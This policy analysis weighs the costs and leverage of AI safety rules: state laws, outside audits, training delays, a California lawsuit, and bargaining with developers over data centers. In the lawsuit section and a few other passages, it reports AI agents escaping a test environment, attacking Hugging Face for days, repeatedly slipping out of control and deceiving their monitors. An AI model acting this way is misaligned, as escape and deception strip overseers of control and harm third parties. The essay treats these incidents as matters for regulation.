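A delay costs far more than an audit. No American law sets a waiting period before a company trains or releases a model, but companies have sometimes chosen to wait. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment, according to TechSpot. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

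The six weeks would cost at most the value of the computing involved. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) said the company expected to need a two-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027. A site of that size standing idle for six weeks would lose $2.3 billion to $2.8 billion in revenue at Cleanview's rate. Anthropic's own cost should be lower because its smaller-scale research would continue and the chips could serve customers in the meantime, though its rivals would gain six weeks on it.

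| Demand | Who makes it | Status | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and report incidents | California | Law, in force | $1 million per violation |
| Publish a framework and report incidents | New York | Law, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |
| Pass a yearly outside audit | Illinois | Law, from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Hire an outside auditor | White House Accord | Voluntary, by December 31, 2026 | None |
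| Delay training by six weeks | Anthropic, of itself | Voluntary | None |

Comparing *C* with *Q* predicts whether a company will leave, but a company that stays can still disobey. If an audit cost a developer $100 million a year in fees, staff time and repairs, one that cared only about money would skip it and pay Illinois $3 million. At Cleanview's rate, a one-gigawatt data center brings in more than $1 million an hour. A developer about to sell shares to the public has other reasons to comply, because an open breach of a safety law could cost its investors much more than the fine. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

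### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

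California wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, restitution, and any profits the company made from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation, as it does for the Southaven turbines. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted one misleading promise to each of a million Californians, the penalty would be $5 billion. Even then, an order about how OpenAI may test its models could cost the company more by slowing its work.

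According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major developer has found. The spokesman pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If he is right, California must decide how much to demand while the company holds most of the information, as regulators had to with the railroads before 2015.

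### One developer at three dates

The one-gigawatt site costed earlier could bear safety demands costing up to $0.75 billion a year before construction and $3.1 billion a year after it. Suppose a single government controls both the site and the safety rules. At first the public gets only taxes and wages from the site, worth $200 million a year. Later the developer's plant feeds the grid and its models run public services. Losing the plant and the models would then cost the public $50 million a day for 200 days, or $10 billion.

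The government considers three demands. A framework with incident reports costs the developer $10 million a year, an audit costs $100 million, and a six-week delay costs $1.4 billion, which is six weeks of the site's revenue at the top of Cleanview's range. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the demands lower its yearly probability by 0.05, 0.3 and 2 percentage points respectively, they are worth $50 million, $300 million and $2 billion a year. Nobody knows the real figures, and the probability figures are the least certain.

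Officials do not know *Q* either. If they consider every value from zero to twice the true one equally likely, they would put the chance that the delay drives the developer away at 93 percent before construction (1.4 ÷ 1.5) and 23 percent after it (1.4 ÷ 6.2).

If an AI developer moves to a place without the safety rule, its model can cause the same catastrophe from there. The government therefore gets *B* only if the company stays, as with a tax, and the stricter condition applies:

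(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

The table gives both sides of this condition in millions of dollars a year.

| Demand | Before building | After building | After the public depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework and reports** | 50 > 1: kept | 50 > 0.3: kept | 50 > 16: kept |
| **Outside audit** | 280 > 13: kept | 295 > 3: kept | 295 > 161: kept |
| **Six-week delay** | 133 < 187: dropped | 1,548 > 45: kept | 1,548 < 2,258: dropped |

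Officials would keep both the framework and the audit at every date, but the margin in favor of the audit shrinks once the public depends on the site. If the developer's consultants then persuaded officials that the developer was twice as likely to leave, officials would drop the audit as well.

The government gets the delay only in the middle column. Before construction, the developer really would go elsewhere, because the delay costs more than the project would earn. In the last column, it would comply if the government insisted, since $1.4 billion is well below $3.1 billion. Officials still drop the demand because they cannot be sure it would comply and would lose $10 billion if they were wrong. They could keep the demand if they could get a substitute in less than about 137 days, but the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

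The middle column overstates the state's bargaining power, because a developer that foresaw the delay would not build, just as the electricity company in Blackmon and Zeckhauser's model would not. Building elsewhere lets the developer avoid the delay only if the rule would not apply there. When the rule applies to everyone who sells in the country, the delay costs the same wherever the developer builds, so it doesn't affect the choice of site. The developer's loss from leaving would then be its income from the country's customers.

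Illinois relies on developers losing more by leaving the state than by complying with its demands. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from Americans. Illinois has just under 4 percent of the population, so its customers would bring in about $750 million. If serving them costs half of that, the developer would give up $375 million a year in profit by leaving the state to avoid a $100 million audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard. About a fifth of Americans live in those three states, so leaving all of them would be very expensive.

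### Whether infrastructure weakens safety rules

Most of the infrastructure that AI companies build serves the companies themselves, and the neighbors of an off-grid plant would keep their electricity if it closed. This weakens the argument that infrastructure protects AI developers from safety demands because the public cannot do without a company that supplies its power or water. Governments rely more on the products these companies sell, so if officials come to fear losing something, it will more likely be a model or a rocket than a gas plant. Basu reports that on the day of the Accord, Trump also unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered portal to federal services.

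The company must also be able to use this dependence in a dispute about safety. Pausing a training run does not switch off a power plant, and an existing model can keep working while its successor is delayed. To use the plant as leverage, the company would have to threaten to cut off electricity over a testing rule it disliked. Elon Musk made a similar threat over SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft in 2025 and withdrew it within hours. A company that cut off power it had contracted to supply to the grid could also face a claim for damages.

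Even if a developer makes no threat, a long delay could leave it unable to pay for its computing, which would put its services at risk. Officials may also hold back without being threatened, as they did for years over air pollution in Gary, Indiana.

The argument also assumes that the officials who would lose the infrastructure write the safety rules. A common objection is that towns and states get the benefits while national governments regulate the models. In the United States, the binding laws on frontier AI come from states, but a similar objection applies because those states mostly don't host the largest new sites. Southaven, GW Ranch, Saline Township and Effingham County are all outside California, New York and Illinois.

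The federal government both benefits from AI developers and makes rules for them. It buys launches and models, and it negotiated the Accord. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's effort to make Anthropic drop its limits on Claude, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the audit dates. Duball notes that Congress has tried to override state AI laws. If it succeeds, the power to set safety rules will move from state governments, which depend little on the developers, to the federal government, which depends on them more.

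Sunk investment might outweigh all this. The hypothetical developer can bear a burden about four times as large after building its plants as before, so the plants give bargaining power to whichever government controls the site. But this helps safety only if that government wants the safety rule. Mississippi could press SpaceXAI over the testing of its models, yet it did not even require air permits for the company's turbines. Illinois wants audits but has no comparable plant to bargain with. Under the present division of powers, sunk plants probably neither help nor harm AI safety much.

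Finally, supplying infrastructure affects safety demands only if it changes what governments would have done anyway. Rivalry with China may matter more. In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic wrote that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of power capacity in a year, against several dozen in the United States, and urged Washington to speed up permits. An official who accepts that comparison will dislike any rule that slows training, even if the developer supplies nothing to the public. Congress is also deadlocked on AI legislation, which Trump opposes.

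The Accord is a small test of these explanations. If supplying the public led to leniency, the biggest suppliers should have received softer terms. SpaceX, which launches most American satellites, accepted the same dates as Anthropic, which the Pentagon had expelled that spring. That fits a general reluctance to regulate better than it fits dependence on particular companies. The evidence is thin because the commitments were voluntary and so weak that there was little to soften. The Justice Department did intervene on behalf of one supplier at Southaven, though in a case about air pollution.

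The two motives can also support each other. A governor who wants a data center can defend a lenient rule by citing competition with China, and it would be hard to tell which reason came first.

### Where governments retreated and where they did not

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as a milder successor. In his veto message Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. That objection may not have been decisive, because SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

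If the companies' presence did influence him, it did so through jobs and taxes. They had mainly offices and well-paid staff in California, which are easier to move than a power plant.

Lawmakers then softened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments in September 2025 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to the present $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the attack on Hugging Face ten months later would not qualify on that ground. The state could still argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitors, which the law treats separately. The analysis does not mention investment or infrastructure, and lawmakers may just have wanted to avoid another veto.

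MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for outside audits in the two earlier states, California and New York, but that neither final law included them.

The Illinois legislature passed the audit requirement by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). The governor signed it in July, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers.

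California's treatment of OpenAI is also evidence that a host government can be willing to act against an AI company. OpenAI needed the attorney general's consent to restructure, and in October 2025 it made concessions to get it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta announced that OpenAI would put safety first and remain in California. The state plainly valued the company's presence, but it still sued OpenAI 13 months later, when at least eight other states were already suing over harm from ChatGPT.

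The federal government also imposed a costly export license requirement in June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models while military units were still using an older Claude model. Officials interrupted the company's business despite the government's reliance on it, though the requirement was not a safety test.

Most of these cases involve demands that the hypothetical developer would accept at any time, so the cases give little guidance on how an American state would treat a host company if a safety rule cost it billions of dollars.

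### Settling terms while the developer needs something

A government can bargain with an AI developer before construction because a large AI site needs many approvals. Anthropic lists land-use and environmental permits, transmission approvals and a grid connection. A developer generally needs all of these except the grid connection before it starts building. Building a gigawatt-scale site takes up to two years, so Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a site would need its approvals by 2026 to be ready in 2028. Much of the best time to bargain over the next generation of training sites has already passed.

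A single state can get only limited concessions at this stage. In the worked example, the government could obtain the audit before construction but not the delay. A state with spare electricity could ask for more, and several states acting together could ask for much more. OpenAI's concessions to California show that governments can have another chance to bargain, since a company may need a government's consent for a merger or restructuring long after its sites are running.

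Early terms also tend not to last, as happened in most Latin American water concessions. California alleges lapses at OpenAI despite the company's promise to put safety first. Terms that specify a date and a test are easier to enforce than a promise to prioritize safety.

### Writing the terms into law

In Guasch's study, concessions whose rules were set in law kept their terms more often than those whose rules were only in the contract. A law can also apply to every AI developer that sells in the state. The Accord's signatories could support a statute that makes their own promises binding on all of these developers. Basu notes that the Accord's text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations."

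A legislature can still repeal or soften a law, as Congress did with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The penalties in the three state laws are also too small to make a company comply with a costly requirement. One remedy would be to set the fine as a share of revenue or a multiple of what the developer saved by disobeying, so that skipping a $100 million audit would cost more than doing it.

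The Illinois deadline has the same weakness as the positive train control law. Every large developer that already qualifies must start its audits on January 1, 2028, and MultiState points out that the industry has about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise. If there are too few competent auditors by then, all the developers will be in breach on the same day, and they could ask together for a blanket extension, as the railroads did in 2015. The state could avoid this by collecting progress reports in 2027 and granting extensions one company at a time, with extra safeguards in the meantime.

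### Keeping a second supplier and preparing a takeover

In the worked example, the expected loss from insisting on the delay is about $2.3 billion a year. If a substitute is already installed and can take over within 10 days, that loss falls to $113 million a year, so the government can keep its demand.

A second supplier helps the government less when a safety rule covers the whole industry. If every developer had to hold back new models for six weeks and all of them objected, the second supplier would be objecting too. The government could fall back on an open-weight model, but if that model's developer ignored the rule, switching to it would weaken the case for imposing the rule on anyone else. A better protection is a contract that requires each supplier to keep existing versions running during a handover period as long as the wait for a substitute, here 200 days.

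A takeover procedure matters when a supplier may go bankrupt. The threat of special administration in Britain may have improved creditors' offers for Thames Water, even though the procedure was not used. An American version for AI developers would need some provisions that a water company's does not. The administrator would need access to the model's weights and enough engineers to run it safely, and someone would have to take over the duty to report incidents. The law should also require any buyer to follow the failed company's safety framework, since the company's voluntary promises might not bind the buyer.

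Preparing the procedure would cost little, and no large developer seems close to needing it. Legislatures should pass such a law before one does, because a legislature that acts during a rescue will also be bargaining with the creditors.

### Joining infrastructure deals to safety rules, or keeping them apart

A government could attach safety demands to something the company needs. In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic asks Washington to lease federal land to developers, partly so that they can avoid state and local zoning. Towns would lose their say over these sites, but the federal government would become both landlord and potential safety regulator. It could make the lease conditional on passing an outside audit. A developer that ignored the audit would risk losing a site worth up to $3.1 billion a year to the company, a thousand times the largest Illinois fine.

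Making safety part of a land deal is risky because a company can then offer a bigger power plant in exchange for a weaker audit, and an official who will get credit for opening the plant has reason to accept. A county has no staff who could judge a safety framework, so it would probably give up the audit.

The agency that orders a safety test should not buy the model, own shares in the developer or answer to a department that does either. This separation protects safety decisions from people with a stake in the outcome. The current task force doesn't meet this standard, because one of its vice chairs runs the Pentagon's dealings with the same companies.

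A government can get most of the benefits of both legislation and lease conditions if a legislature sets the safety rule first and the lease requires the tenant to obey it. Officials negotiating the lease then cannot weaken the rule, and the company risks losing what it has invested in the site if it breaks the rule. The threat to end the lease has to remain believable after the public comes to rely on the power station. The government could therefore lease the power station and the data center separately, so that it could close the data center without cutting off the electricity.
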